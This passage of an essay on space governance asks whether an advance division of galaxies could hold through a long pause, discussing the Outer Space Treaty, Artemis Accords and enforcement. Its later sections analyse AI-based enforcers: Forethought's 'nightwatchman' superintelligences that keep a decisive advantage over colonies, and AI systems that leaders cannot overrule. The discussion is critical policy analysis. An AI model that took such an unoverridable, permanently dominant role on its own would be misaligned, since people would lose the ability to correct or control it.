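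If this is right, we can learn little from the treaty's first six decades about how well it would hold up once claims were worth having. Those decades do suggest that governments as impatient as today's will not race for distant galaxies, though more patient governments might.

### What Article II would mean for an advance division

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty bans national appropriation by claim of sovereignty, use, occupation or "any other means", which leaves little room for an advance division. A new treaty that gave China an exclusive right to a tenth of the sky would count as appropriation on most readings, even if it never mentioned sovereignty and no Chinese probe ever left the solar system. Giving the titles to individuals would probably not avoid the problem. The Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for what their citizens do in space, and a government that promised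 to defend its citizens' galaxies would be hard to distinguish from one that claimed the galaxies itself.

The parties could amend the treaty, but an amendment takes effect only once a majority of them accept it, and it binds only those that do. A state can also withdraw by giving a year's notice. Neither amendment nor withdrawal would bind the states that wanted to keep the treaty as it is. They would be in much the same position as France after Tordesillas, and could insist that all of space was still free for them to explore and use.

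A division might comply with Article II if it consisted only of promises to stay away. Spain and Portugal made such promises in 1494 alongside their claims. Two powers could each agree not to send probes into the other's part of the sky, and neither would have to claim ownership of anything. Each would then have rights only against the other. Lawyers might still object if these two were the only states able to leave the solar system, since they would have divided everything between them. A promise to stay away would also be harder to trade or inherit than a title.

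Until the parties agree on a division, however, Article II helps them because it denies legal title to anyone who arrives early. A state that sends a probe to a star before the negotiations gains no legal claim to it by doing so.

### The dispute over space resources

On 6 September 2026, President Trump posted "The Moon Is Ours" on social media with a picture of an American flag on the lunar surface. Hindustan Times' *No country owns the Moon* points out that the claim contradicts the Outer Space Treaty. A Russian industry expert quoted in TASS's *No state can appropriate the Moon under international law* said the same the next day. Very few lawyers would defend the post, but lawyers do disagree about whether someone who cannot own any part of the Moon can own what they dig out of it.

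The treaty has no detailed rules on mining, so some countries have written their own. Under the American law of 2015, citizens have rights to the resources they recover, but those rights do not give the United States sovereignty over any celestial body. An Italian law enacted in June 2025 covers the use of resources as part of a general framework for space activities, according to *Redefining the Rules for a New Generation of National Laws and Agreements* (Mak 2025).

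The Artemis Accords extend the American position to other governments. In 2020, the United States and seven other countries launched these non-binding principles for exploring the Moon and beyond. Signatories affirm that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". They may also set up safety zones around their operations, where others are expected to coordinate with them to avoid interference.

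Membership of the Artemis Accords is growing quickly. Malta was the 65th country to sign, as Tech Times' *Artemis Accords Update* (2026) reported in May, and Vietnam became the 78th on 28 October, according to VietnamPlus' *US welcomes Vietnam’s accession to Artemis Accords on space exploration* (2026). China and Russia have refused to join and are planning a lunar base together. A 2011 US law also bars NASA from cooperating with the Chinese government.

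The Stimson Center, an American research institute, finds the Artemis Accords hard to reconcile with Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, because extraction implies ownership and the article rules out appropriation "by means of use". The International Institute of Space Law's *Space Resources* disagrees, describing an emerging consensus that states may permit extraction as long as nobody claims the territory. The European Society of International Law's *Space Mining in Practice* calls the legality of space mining highly controversial among states and experts.

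The Moon Agreement prohibits ownership of resources "in place", meaning before anyone removes them, and would have all countries share the benefits of mining. Reason's *Why You Can't Settle Mars or Colonize the Moon* (2026), which argues for private property in space, warns that a successful lawsuit under the agreement would permanently scare investors away from asteroid mining. It says such a lawsuit is unlikely to succeed because so few countries have joined.

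A working group of the United Nations committee on outer space has been drafting principles on space resources since March 2025. One provisional change to the draft stated that extraction is not in itself appropriation. SRI (2025) welcomed the change in comments to the group, arguing that investors need this certainty. The group published a consolidated draft in September 2026. Ünüvar (2026), in *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS*, thinks the principles may become the foundation of international law on the subject, but they are not binding and governments are still negotiating them. The group has planned six meetings before the committee's legal experts reconvene in April 2027.

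On the American view, a miner owns ice only after extracting it. Even if that view prevails, it will not support an advance division, which assigns resources that nobody has extracted. It also lets whoever arrives first take the best deposits. If the same rule applied to stars and galaxies, the fastest power would get the most, and a state that expected to fall behind would have a strong reason to break a pause.

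Competition for the Moon's south pole may soon test the ban on claims. International Business Times' *Who Owns the Moon?* reports that NASA plans to build a permanent base there by 2032 for roughly $20 billion, and China and Russia want theirs near the same pole. Good sites with water ice are scarce. The Stimson Center sees no clear legal basis for deciding between the two sides if they choose overlapping sites. A permanent safety zone around a base would come close to ownership of the site.

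Cutie and colleagues propose that states register where, when and why they intend to operate, and take disputes to arbitration. They point out that arbitration has settled disputes over maritime resources peacefully. It did so in the Bay of Bengal, but the stronger party in the South China Sea dispute ignored the ruling.

### Respect for the rules, or nothing worth taking?

To judge whether an agreement restrained anyone, we need to know whether a signatory could have taken more and what it stood to gain.

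| Agreement and place | Signatory able to take more | What it stood to gain | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tordesillas, the Amazon | Portugal | Slaves, forest products and land | Moved in and kept most of it |
| Zaragoza, the Philippines | Spain | A base for trade with Asia | Moved in and kept them |
| Secret protocol, the Soviet sphere | Germany, or so its leaders believed | Farmland and oil | Invaded |
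| Law of the Sea, South China Sea | China | Fish, gas and military bases | Stayed despite the ruling |
| Law of the Sea, Bay of Bengal | India | Possible gas fields | Accepted the ruling |
| Antarctic Treaty | The United States and the Soviet Union | Very little at the time | Made no claims |
| Outer Space Treaty, the Moon | The United States | Prestige, but little income | Made no claims |

In four of the five cases where a signatory had a lot to gain and thought it could succeed, it took more than its share. No signatory was in that position under the two agreements that banned new claims, which happened to cover the least profitable places. The table therefore can't show that banning claims works better than dividing territory.

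Such a small sample would prove little even if every case had the same outcome. It is also biased, because historians write more about broken agreements than about boundaries that everyone respects. Nearly all exclusive economic zones have survived without serious challenge, and counting each one separately would make advance division look much more reliable. The cases also differ in important ways, such as whether people already lived in the territory, whether the agreement was public and whether the signatories had nuclear weapons.

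Respect for the rules probably explains some of the restraint. India gave up a claim it could have pressed, and American law disclaims sovereignty over celestial bodies even though no court could punish the United States for claiming it. But both countries gave up little, and a state that obeys a treaty when it loses only a few thousand square kilometres of sea might still break one to gain half of the reachable universe.

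The agreements that have lasted are also young. A treaty with a 1% chance of collapsing each year has about a 55% chance of lasting 59 years, the age of the Outer Space Treaty, but practically no chance of lasting 10,000. State A needs to be 86% confident that the treaty will last before it will wait through a pause of that length, so the annual risk would have to be about 1 in 65,000. The Outer Space Treaty's survival is too short to distinguish a risk that small from one of 1% a year, even if low stakes played no part in it.

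## What could make the division hold?

State A, the declining power in the earlier examples, needs to be about 86% confident that its rival will still honour their division when the pause ends. Law and reputation give much less confidence than that against a rival that has become far stronger. Physical obstacles might give more. Taking another party's galaxies might use more resources than the galaxies are worth, or the parties might build something that could stop anyone who tried.

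### Attack and defence between the stars

Defence dominance means that defending a place requires far fewer resources than conquering it. If this holds between stars, parties who already possess their shares hardly need a treaty. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes this possibility, in which each star or galaxy could govern itself without much fear of conquest.

Distance is the main reason to expect the division to hold. An attacker 100 light years away sees its target as it was a century ago, and its forces need at least another century to get there. By then the defender has had at least 200 years to build things the attacker knew nothing about. The attacker also has to send everything it uses across that distance, and slow down whatever it wants to keep on arrival, while the defender can draw on a whole star. An attacker who wants the star must not only destroy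 the defender's equipment but also occupy the star and keep surviving machines from rebuilding.

Attackers would also have some advantages. A one-kilogram projectile at 90% of the speed of light carries as much energy as 28 megatons of TNT, more than half the yield of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. A defender 100 light years away could see the launch about 11 years before the impact. At 99.9% of the speed of light, the warning would shrink to about five weeks, and a laser beam would give none. Because a planet cannot dodge, while a cloud of small machines around a star can spread out and absorb losses, defence looks much stronger for a galaxy that machines hold than for one full of people.

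Nobody has fought a war between stars, so all of this is inferred from physics. The only practical experience comes from Earth's orbit, where attackers seem to have the advantage. The United States, Russia, China and India have each destroyed one of their own satellites with a missile. Satellites follow predictable paths and have little room to manoeuvre. Elsewhere in the solar system, light travels between planets in minutes or hours, so an attacker could watch its target closely and send reinforcements. Defence is therefore likely to be weakest within the solar system, where all the parties will be during the pause.

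### Empty galaxies and a single exit

Defence dominance favours whoever already holds a territory, and during the pause nobody holds any of the distant galaxies. A may have title to 55% of the sky, but if its rival's probes land there first, A has to attack and the rival gets the defender's advantage. Strong defences therefore make it *more* worthwhile to arrive first. Suppose a probe can double its industry every month after landing. After a year it will have 4,096 times its initial industry, and an identical probe that arrives then will be unlikely to dislodge it.

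Every probe also has to leave from the same solar system. A party that dominated the space around the Sun could wreck others' launchers or shoot down their probes on the way out, keeping them from reaching their galaxies without going there itself. Controlling even a small part of the Sun's output might be enough, since a thousandth of it is roughly 20 billion times the power humanity uses today.

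The protection would come too late, because A's galaxies become hard to take only after its probes have left and established themselves there. If A has become much weaker by the end of the pause, its rival can stop the probes from leaving.

The temptation to launch early may be weaker than this suggests, because fast probes overtake slow ones. If two probes left for Andromeda together, one travelling at 99% of the speed of light would arrive about 23,000 years after one travelling at 99.9%. A party that broke the pause with slower probes could therefore lose Andromeda to a rival that launched faster ones 20,000 years later. But the difference in travel time to the nearest star is only two weeks, so a head start matters much more than speed there. A cheater might also settle nearby stars first and use their energy to launch better probes.

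If this is right, the pause should be easiest to keep while everyone expects probes to improve a great deal, and hardest once the technology is so close to its limits that waiting no longer brings a faster probe.

### Occupying galaxies without using them

The parties could try to solve the timing problem by occupying their shares before they deliberate. Each would send probes to its own galaxies with orders to build defences, keep others out and leave everything else alone until the owner had decided how to use them. A later shift in power on Earth would then matter much less, because the weaker side's share would already be guarded.

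Most of the guards would still be travelling when the pause ended, which is acceptable only if nobody can overtake them. A probe bound for Andromeda with a 10,000-year head start would have to travel at about 99.6% of the speed of light to stay ahead of every possible pursuer. For a galaxy a billion light years away, it would need about 99.999%, even ignoring the expansion of space. The parties would therefore have to develop nearly the best probes that physics allows before the pause began, and the balance of power might shift in the meantime.

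Launching early would interfere little with the reflection, because the owner could still decide afterwards how to use nearly all of its share. Messages travel at the speed of light, so orders sent at the end of a 10,000-year pause would reach Andromeda no more than 10,000 years after the probes. The owner would lose touch only with galaxies at the very edge, which the expansion of space would carry beyond the reach of any message during the pause. But the probes would have to tell genuine orders from forged ones for millions of years, even if their owner had meanwhile split into several governments that each claimed to be in charge.

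Guards would be much harder to tell from settlers. A probe that can hold a galaxy has to copy itself, mine asteroids and build weapons around a great many stars. The same machine could develop the galaxy, or attack the next one, as soon as its owner told it to. Guards around nearby stars could also strengthen their owner during the pause by sending back resources or weapons. It would also be hard to call this period a pause when the parties had already launched vast numbers of armed machines that copy themselves.

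### A nightwatchman on every probe

Forethought's proposal would also send guards with the probes, but the guards would follow a common code instead of obeying the owner of each share. *AI 2040*'s supplement on space governance briefly mentions the idea as a way to enforce property rights, and Forethought worked it out in more detail in August 2026. The idea is named after the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", a government that protects people and their property, enforces contracts and does nothing else.

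The case for preventing violations within each galaxy begins with the claim that punishment from other galaxies would come too late. If an aggressor conquers a galaxy, its neighbours may need millions of years to learn about it and prepare a response. By comparison, a footnote in Forethought's text cites Kevin Kohler's observation that past empires could hold together with communication delays of up to about three months, roughly the time a ship took to sail from England to Australia. Each neighbour would also rather strengthen its own defences than fight a distant war.

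Every probe leaving the solar system would therefore carry a superintelligent AI, the nightwatchman. It would maintain a decisive strategic advantage over everyone in the colony the probe founded by monitoring industrial growth and the creation of new AIs. It would stop any further probe from leaving without a copy of the nightwatchman, so every new colony would have one too. Apart from enforcing the code, it would let the inhabitants govern themselves however they liked.

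The code would have to prevent people from seizing others' resources. It would also forbid wasteful races, in which rivals burn up the resources of stars to push more and more probes closer to the speed of light. It would ban creating astronomical amounts of suffering and doing anything that might destroy the universe, such as triggering vacuum decay. In this hypothetical event, a bubble expands at the speed of light and destroys all the particles in its path. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate that there is about a 25% chance that an advanced civilisation could trigger vacuum decay deliberately.

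Owners could also ask nightwatchmen to enforce contracts between galaxies, which would help with moral trade. For example, someone on Earth might promise to create blissful minds for a person in Andromeda, who promises to run copies of the Earth person in return. Without a nightwatchman, either could cheat for more than two million years before the other could find out, and even then it might be hard to tell from outside which kind of mind a computer was running.

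Forethought wants the nightwatchmen to be reliable enough that the expected number of failures, across all civilisations and the entire future, is well below one. If each of the 10²¹ or more stars within reach had a nightwatchman, each nightwatchman would need less than a one in 10²¹ chance of ever failing. Preventing vacuum decay might require this, because one failure could destroy everything. Protecting property should require less reliability. If defence dominates, a colony that escaped its nightwatchman would still find it hard to conquer settled neighbours, though it could grab places that nobody had reached. Forethought accepts that the code could specify stricter enforcement for some rules than others.

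The proposal has serious drawbacks, several of which Forethought concedes. The most obvious is lock-in, a decision that later generations cannot realistically undo. A code that was too broad or too hard to change could prevent moral and social progress. People would find ways around a code that was too narrow, or rewrite one that was too easy to change for their own ends. Forethought therefore wants people to settle the final version, if there is one, only after careful reflection.

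A single bug could also put every colony at risk, because identical nightwatchmen would all have it and would all be more powerful than the people they guarded. Using several designs would reduce that risk but make it more likely that at least one design had a flaw. If ten designs each had an independent 1% chance of a fatal flaw, the chance that at least one had it would be almost 10%. That is a bad trade where a single failure could destroy the universe, but it might be a good one for property, since a flaw in one design would expose only a tenth of the shares.

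The surveillance might have to cover every large industrial facility in every star system. Forethought acknowledges that some people's ideas of freedom, self-determination or privacy would rule this out. It suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once people had settled every reachable star and the expansion of space had separated the galaxies for good. On plausible theories of cosmology, most lives might come after that point. But the shutdown would leave nobody to prevent extreme suffering in the isolated galaxies.

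Forethought would not trust any present government with such a system, and says it would probably oppose the idea without strong guarantees that a nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code. It expects such guarantees to become possible eventually, but that is a demanding expectation, because engineers would have to prove in advance how a mind far more capable than their own would behave for billions of years.

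If it worked, a nightwatchman could protect A's galaxies from even a very large shift in power after launch. A rival that came to dominate Earth could not make distant nightwatchmen hand over A's galaxies unless it controlled the updates to their code. Forethought wants nightwatchmen to accept new rules from "legitimate authorities", for example after a vote by everyone. A dominant power might rig such a vote to move the boundaries. The designers could prevent this by making the boundaries the one part of the code that nobody could update. But any mistakes in the original division would then be permanent.

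The nightwatchmen would protect nothing before launch. Forethought may want to delay expansion until people have reflected on the code, and it thinks sending probes ahead of the nightwatchmen would be imprudent, because a rogue colony might outrun or overpower a nightwatchman that arrived late. The nightwatchmen would therefore start work only after the pause. By then, A's rival might be strong enough to dictate the code or to launch its own probes without nightwatchmen.

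A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *A nightwatchman on every probe* preferred to start within the solar system. People would get ten times their current resources, then ten times more, and so on until they were using their full share of the Sun's energy, and they could see what went wrong at each step. This would be a good way to find flaws in a nightwatchman before sending out billions of copies. But the early steps would distribute the kind of resources that make their owners stronger, so those steps would need guarding too.

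### Guarding the solar system

Before they leave, the parties could restrain one another by growing in step and remaining able to hurt each other. In the version in Moorhouse's paper on early agreements, published by Forethought, each side watches the other's growth and retaliates against small violations, so that no single act of cheating can be decisive. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 helped to keep both superpowers vulnerable by limiting their defences against nuclear missiles. *AI 2040* applies the same idea to computing. According to Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, the United States, China and the rest of the world split computing power and robots 35/20/45, and the United States puts new datacentres in Mongolia and China puts its own in Canada, where the other power could easily attack them. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*,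 objects that this could tempt a government to strike first, or to destroy the datacentres during a false alarm. Mutual vulnerability can survive a moderate shift in power, since a small nuclear arsenal can deter a large one, but not a shift so large that one side could disarm the other or shield itself from retaliation. To prevent such a shift, the parties would have to keep their growth in balance for the whole pause.

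A state could also bind itself by handing some decisions to AI systems that its leaders cannot overrule. Forethought suggests systems that would retaliate even after retaliation had stopped making sense, or that would damage their own state if it broke the agreement. In *AI 2040*, as Scott Alexander explains on Astral Codex Ten, an AI in charge of the nuclear weapons refuses to launch them for someone attempting a coup. In principle, this approach could work even after a very large shift in power, because it doesn't depend on the weaker side being able to hit back. But the weaker side has to be sure that the systems do what their owner claims and that they control everything that matters. A state that grows a thousandfold during the pause will have nearly all its strength in factories and weapons built after the first inspections. The blog Bayesian Investor quotes an essay expressing the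 hope that powerful AI can enforce the promises of rising states, but the blog expects such enforcement to be fairly weak when *AI 2040*'s agreement needs it. *AI 2040* also relies on lie detection. According to the LessWrong post *Plan A by AI 2040*, this makes the scenario's international agreements more stable because cheats need an excuse for refusing a test. Passing the test would show that today's leaders intend to comply, but A needs to know whether leaders thousands of years from now will.

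Alternatively, the parties could build an enforcer together, such as an impartial military controlled by AI systems that both sides had designed and inspected. In the past, any world police force strong enough to be credible would also have been the most valuable thing in the world to capture. Moorhouse, in his paper for Forethought, hopes that AI could make the enforcer tamper-proof and its motives easy to verify. Its job during the pause would be manageable, because it would only have to control the way out of one solar system. It could also cope with a large shift in power between A and its rival, as long as it remained stronger than both of them. Staying stronger would be difficult over long periods. If the rival's strength grew 1% a year faster than the enforcer's, the ratio of its strength to the enforcer's would increase about 20,000-fold in a thousand years. The parties would have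 to limit their own growth or let the enforcer grow with them, and either way they would live under something that could overpower them all. Moorhouse is unsure whether any combination of these devices would make such a high-stakes deal possible, though he is more hopeful than not.

### Why not just guard the pause?

An enforcer that could keep a dominant power out of its rival's galaxies could presumably also stop that power from launching probes. The parties could then ban launches, deliberate for as long as they liked and decide afterwards who should own what. On this view, an advance division is unnecessary, because it would hold only if such an enforcer existed.

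Banning launches looks like the easier task, since inspectors would have to watch one solar system instead of 20 billion galaxies, but it would get harder as technology improved. Accelerating one kilogram to 99% of the speed of light takes at least as much energy as humanity now uses in eight hours, and that much energy use would be hard to hide. A civilisation that used a thousandth of the Sun's output would use the same amount in about a millionth of a second. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes a similar problem for AI treaties. Once people can train dangerous AI on the kind of hardware that universities own, a government can no longer rely on catching everyone who cheats.

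The parties could slow this down by limiting capacity as well as launches. One reader, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040*, argued that any long freeze on AI should also reduce the number of chips and factories, so that anyone who left the deal would take as long as possible to resume the race. Parties to a pause could similarly agree to keep launchers and solar-powered industry small. Cheating would then require years of easily noticed construction, giving the others time to respond.

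Friedman reports that *AI 2040*'s own analysis gives its agreement roughly a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If that risk stayed constant, it would be about 6% a year, and A could be 86% confident of the agreement's survival for only a little over two years. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander lists some discouraging precedents from arms control. Russia and the United States kept the START and New START treaties going for a few decades, but New START was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

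The AI Futures Project plans to use the time a slowdown provides before the deal breaks down, so its agreement doesn't need to last for thousands of years. Hamamoto quotes the project's expectation that even a well-run halt to advanced AI "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so". An AI treaty denies governments things they want now, whereas a ban on settling distant galaxies would require most of them to give up very little. The annual risk that a pause in space settlement collapses is therefore probably well below 6%. But it would have to be about 4,000 times lower than 6% before A could feel safe for 10,000 years.

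Friedman argues that monitoring can reveal whether a state has broken a rule but cannot give it a reason to keep accepting the rules as technology, leaders and relative power change. Guarding the pause without dividing the resources has this problem. A simple ban on launches leaves A's original reason for fighting early in place, so A has no reason to help build the enforcer. Promising A a share gives it a reason to help, and also defines what the enforcer should protect once the ban ends.

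A fixed share also changes how good the enforcer has to be. Suppose a cheater who succeeds takes everything, while one who fails gets nothing, or a single unit in Moorhouse's model. Each party then compares its chance of success with what it would get by complying. The next table shows the percentage of attempts the enforcer would have to stop to make cheating unattractive. It assumes that without a division, the rival will bargain hard after the pause, which leaves A with 20% in the linear case. With a division, A has 55% in that case, and the two have equal shares in the logarithmic case.

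| Who might cheat | Utility | Without a division | With a division |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Linear | 80% | 45% |
| The rival | Linear | 20% | 55% |
| A | Logarithmic | 70% | 7.5% |
| The rival | Logarithmic | Almost none | 7.5% |

An enforcer has to deter whichever party has the least to lose. With linear utility, the division reduces the success rate the enforcer needs from 80% to 55%, and with logarithmic utility from 70% to 7.5%. A division therefore makes a mediocre enforcer much more useful, especially if the parties are risk-averse.

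The rival, however, has more to gain by cheating than it would without a division, because it has given up the large share that its future strength would have won. This makes the enforcer's job harder in one respect, since it must now deter a party that may keep growing stronger. Stopping 55% of the rival's attempts could be harder than stopping 80% of A's.

People might also defend the division because it provides a clear test of cheating. During the pause, a ban on launches provides a clearer one, because any probe that leaves the solar system breaks the ban, wherever it is going. To enforce a division, inspectors would have to know each probe's destination, and probes can change course. Boundaries become useful when the ban ends. A probe in somebody else's part of the sky then clearly breaks the agreement, but without boundaries the parties would have to argue about how many galaxies were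 too many for one party to take.

The division could matter most if the pause broke down. If nobody owned anything, a single launch would threaten what everyone else hoped to get, and they would all have to race. If they had agreed shares, a party that launched early might settle only its own galaxies, and the others could leave theirs empty and go on deliberating for as long as they wished. But they would have to believe that the early launcher's probes would stop at the boundary. One way to convince them would be to let them inspect a nightwatchman on board before launch.

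## What would be lost by dividing before reflecting?

A long reflection is supposed to let people think before they make their biggest decisions. Dividing resources in advance would make one of those decisions too early, because it would fix how much of the future each party's values will shape before anyone has learned which values survive scrutiny. In *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill lists a long reflection and a "grand bargain", in which different value systems split the universe's resources, as separate proposals for a stage on the way to a very good future. An advance division would combine the two, with the bargain coming before the reflection.

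Dividing resources first is a hedge against a reflection that goes badly, and it loses the most value when the reflection would have gone well without it. Suppose that after thousands of years, the owners of 70% of cosmic resources agree on the best use for them, while the owners of the other 30% disagree. The majority can then carry out its plan only in its own galaxies. If the parties had left ownership open and then voted, the majority's plan would have covered everything. The division therefore wastes up to 30% of the universe if the majority is right, but saves up to 30% if the majority is wrong.

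### What the signatories might misjudge

In a paper for Forethought, Moorhouse's main worry about early deals is that people may not be ready to make them. Moorhouse distinguishes bad luck from bad reasoning. A homeowner who buys insurance and never has a fire loses the premiums but hasn't made a mistake. Someone who gives up a claim to distant galaxies because they can't imagine wanting more than they have, and later thinks of many uses for them, might have avoided the mistake by thinking longer. Most societies stop children from marrying, taking on debt or signing long employment contracts for this reason, and today's governments may understand galaxies about as poorly as children understand those commitments.

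Mistakes of this kind are also hard to repair. Moorhouse points out that people who sell too cheaply may be unable to earn the wealth back if their labour is no longer worth much. A state that signs away too many galaxies is in an even worse position, because nobody can make new galaxies.

Tomasik thinks the small but growing movement to reduce the suffering of wild animals could become much larger, so he would not accept an early compromise that offered it little. He compares this to the choice start-up founders face between selling now and hoping for a better price. Holding out can also be a mistake. Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010, and by 2012 the whole company was worth less than that on the stock market.

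If states divide the universe among themselves, a movement whose views few people hold today would probably have no part in the negotiations. Its views would get a share only if some owner later adopted them.

Unequal understanding makes the problem worse. Moorhouse fears that the wealthy and well-connected would be the first to understand what claims to space are worth, as insiders did when most Russians sold their privatisation vouchers. Two governments could be just as unequal if one had much better AI advisers, or if one side's leaders did not trust the advice they got. Both would sign willingly, even though one did not know the value of what it was giving up.

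### A permanent domain for autocracies

Some critics of *AI 2040* fear that a deal with China would guarantee a dictator part of the universe forever. That part might hold as many as 10⁵² people over the whole future. Even if they lived fairly good lives, they would depend on the will of one ruler or on an ideology they could not change.

Better enforcement makes this objection stronger. Guards that keep a rival out of an autocracy's galaxies also keep out anyone who wants to help the people living there. Forethought notes in its nightwatchman proposal that even without guards, strong natural defences might leave other civilisations unable to stop one that was creating suffering on an astronomical scale.

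But refusing to sign would not remove autocracies from the future. If a democracy and an autocracy were equally likely to win a contest for everything, the autocracy would get half on average, the same share that an equal division would give it for certain. The division is better if making half the universe free matters more than freeing the other half as well. That is plausible if free societies can trade with autocratic ones, give the people living under them somewhere to go, or show those people another way to live.

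It is also uncertain which galaxies would end up under autocrats. MacAskill warns that even democratic countries could well become autocratic once their economies and armies no longer need human labour. A democracy that is given galaxies today might be a dictatorship by the end of the reflection, and an autocracy might have reformed by then.

### Would present inequality become permanent?

Critics of *AI 2040* also object that letting people sell their claims to space would make one decade's distribution of wealth permanent. They argue that this inequality could affect how long people live, as well as how much luxury they enjoy. A thousand galaxies contain roughly a thousand times as much usable energy as one, and people who ran their minds on computers could use that energy to live longer. The owner of one galaxy would still have an extremely long life, but it might be only a thousandth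 as long as that of someone who owned a thousand.

The critics add that the prospect of such a freeze would make people behave badly now. If people expect to keep whatever they hold at the division, they have a reason to take reckless bets beforehand and to oppose any safety measure that delays their profits.

LawAI's *Liberalism Forever* (2026) offers a historical reason for optimism. Marx saw real dangers in industrialisation, such as falling wages and the concentration of capital and power, and concluded that only a radical change of system could prevent a crisis. Wages are now far higher than in Marx's time, and according to LawAI, inequality is lower and political power is more widely spread. LawAI credits liberal institutions, including property rights, freedom of contract and democratic government, with averting the outcomes Marx predicted.

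The comparison with nineteenth-century industrial societies is a better argument for property in general than for permanent ownership. Workers then could strike, and governments needed them as soldiers and taxpayers. People whose labour nobody needs would have much less to bargain with. Industrial societies also kept changing who owned what through taxes, inheritance and new laws, and a division made in advance has to resist such changes.

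However, states that divide resources in advance don't have to copy the present distribution of wealth. They could give each person an equal share and forbid its sale, which would resolve many of the critics' complaints. Inequality between the states is harder to avoid, because the strongest won't accept much less than they could take by force. Even so, a fixed 60:40 split may be much more equal than what a dominant power would leave its rival later.

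### People and minds without a seat

Most people affected by a division could not take part in making it. MacAskill asks whether an equal division among all people should include future generations, past generations or digital people, and says he has no good answer. Even people alive now are represented unevenly. *Influencing United Nations Space Governance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that rich countries have too much say in decisions about space, although most people in future generations will be born in the regions with the least say.

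Digital minds are the largest group that an early division might leave out. MacAskill expects almost all future beings to be digital, because digital minds could multiply faster than humans, use less energy and live in many more places. Humans might own them, as people own software today, or they might have the same rights as humans, in which case their numbers would quickly give them almost all the votes. A division among today's states would favour ownership from the start, because the minds that later filled a galaxy would live on somebody else's property.

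The parties also cannot count on digital minds to object during the pause. MacAskill expects the companies that build AIs to train them not to ask for rights, so that the companies can keep owning them and profiting from their work.

Setting aside some resources for latecomers helps less than it might seem to. Suppose ten billion people keep 80% of cosmic resources and leave 20% for digital minds, and ten trillion of them later qualify. Each human would have 4,000 times as much as each digital mind. To give everyone the same amount, the original owners would have had to set aside 99.9%.

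### What owners could still change

Defenders of an early division can reply that it leaves open how every galaxy will be used. Moorhouse suggests that early deals explicitly settle only who owns what, not how it is used. If the reflection then convinced every owner that some neglected group mattered, they could all act on that conclusion, and the original shares would make little difference.

This reply depends on owners being willing to change their minds. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040*, one reader predicted that some religious believers would tell their AI assistants to keep them faithful, and that others would copy them to show their loyalty. If that is right, some owners will spend the pause making sure that it doesn't change them. Another reader doubted that dogmatic settlers would keep the same dogma for more than a few thousand years, and thought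 that any who did would own only a small part of the universe. This reader also suggested a rule against permanent commitments by people who do not know what they are giving up.

Owners who still disagree after reflecting can make moral trades. Tomasik imagines a conflict between deep ecologists, who want to preserve ecosystems along with the suffering in them, and animal welfarists, who would remove habitats to end that suffering. If the two sides are equally strong and fight for control, each can expect a value of 50 out of 100. They might instead agree to remove 60% of the animals that suffer, spare the large and rare species the ecologists care about most, and replace some of the others with robots or simulations that feel no pain. Each side might value this outcome at 60.

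Groups that own fixed shares could make the same kind of bargain, and the pause would be a good time to do it. As Tomasik says, bargaining is fast, reliable and easy to verify on Earth, but it would not be once the traders lived in different galaxies.

Trade cannot correct every mistake, though. A party that has signed away nearly everything has little left to offer to get it back. Some people refuse to put a price on what they hold sacred. Tomasik reports that offers of money tend to make such people less willing to compromise, though they may exchange one sacred value for another. Future generations and digital minds gain nothing from trade unless some owner already cares about them. Trade can also reward threats, since an owner could plan something horrible just to be paid to stop.

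The parties could also agree in advance that their shares will depend on the results of the reflection. Moorhouse gives an example with two people, Ava and Ben, who hold 50 units of resources each. There is a 10% chance that a moral theory is true, in which case every unit can do 100 times as much good. Ava cares only about doing good, while Ben values resources equally whether or not the theory is true. They agree that Ben will give Ava all 50 of his units if the theory turns out true, and that she will give him 6 of hers if it doesn't. Ben's expected holdings rise from 50 units to 50.4, and the expected good that Ava does rises from 545 to about 1,040.

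A clause like this would make shares depend on what people learn instead of on how strong they become. But it would leave Ben with a 10% chance of owning nothing. No cautious state would accept that risk, so states could bet only a small part of their shares. The gains for two equal powers are also limited, because even one that cares far more about a particular outcome can at most double its holdings in that outcome.

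### Rules for every owner

Common rules could protect people in every share whatever its owner believes. *AI 2040* would ban slavery and torture everywhere, and Forethought's nightwatchmen would prevent suffering on an astronomical scale. Such rules would also keep some of the worst threats out of moral trade. A commenter on *AI 2040* suggested a right to leave, which would give people in an autocracy's galaxies some protection, though someone would have to offer them another place to live.

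Writing the rules requires some of the wisdom that the parties have not yet acquired. *AI 2040*'s supplement on space governance concedes that superintelligent AIs might need to reflect seriously to work out what the bans cover, including which experiences count as negative. A reader asked why AIs that could answer such questions should not spend a little longer and solve the rest of moral philosophy before anyone negotiated over space. A co-author of the scenario replied that this was basically the right approach and that the epilogue only sketched what the result might look like. He also acknowledged that making AIs good at philosophy may be very difficult.

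In *AI 2040*, philosophy can come first because the United States and China already have their rivalry under control by then. In an advance division, the parties have to fix their shares early, but they can settle the rules later, since nobody needs rules for distant galaxies until the first probes leave. They could use the pause to decide, for example, what counts as torture.

They would still have to agree at the start on who will decide. Aviel Parrack, in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks it may be possible to "softly lock-in" definitions of catastrophe and tyranny that people can amend later. A ban on tyranny would answer the objection about autocracies, but an autocracy would be very unlikely to sign it. Letting people amend the definition would also be dangerous, because a state that became dominant could redefine tyranny to include its rival's government and then confiscate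 the rival's galaxies.

Rules against the worst outcomes would not produce the best ones either. A critic in the discussion of *AI 2040* thought that bans on slavery and torture were nowhere near enough, and argued that using galaxies badly would be an enormous loss even if nobody in them suffered. A defender answered that the obvious alternative was a fight over whose values would rule everywhere. Both could be right, in which case avoiding the fight would mean accepting the loss.

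### Safeguards, and who would control them

In his paper for Forethought, Moorhouse considers several safeguards for early deals, including a cap on how much anyone could sign away, for example 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. A cap would suit individuals who might sell too soon, but it would suit two rival states much less, because a treaty that covered only a tenth of the universe would leave them the other nine-tenths to fight over.

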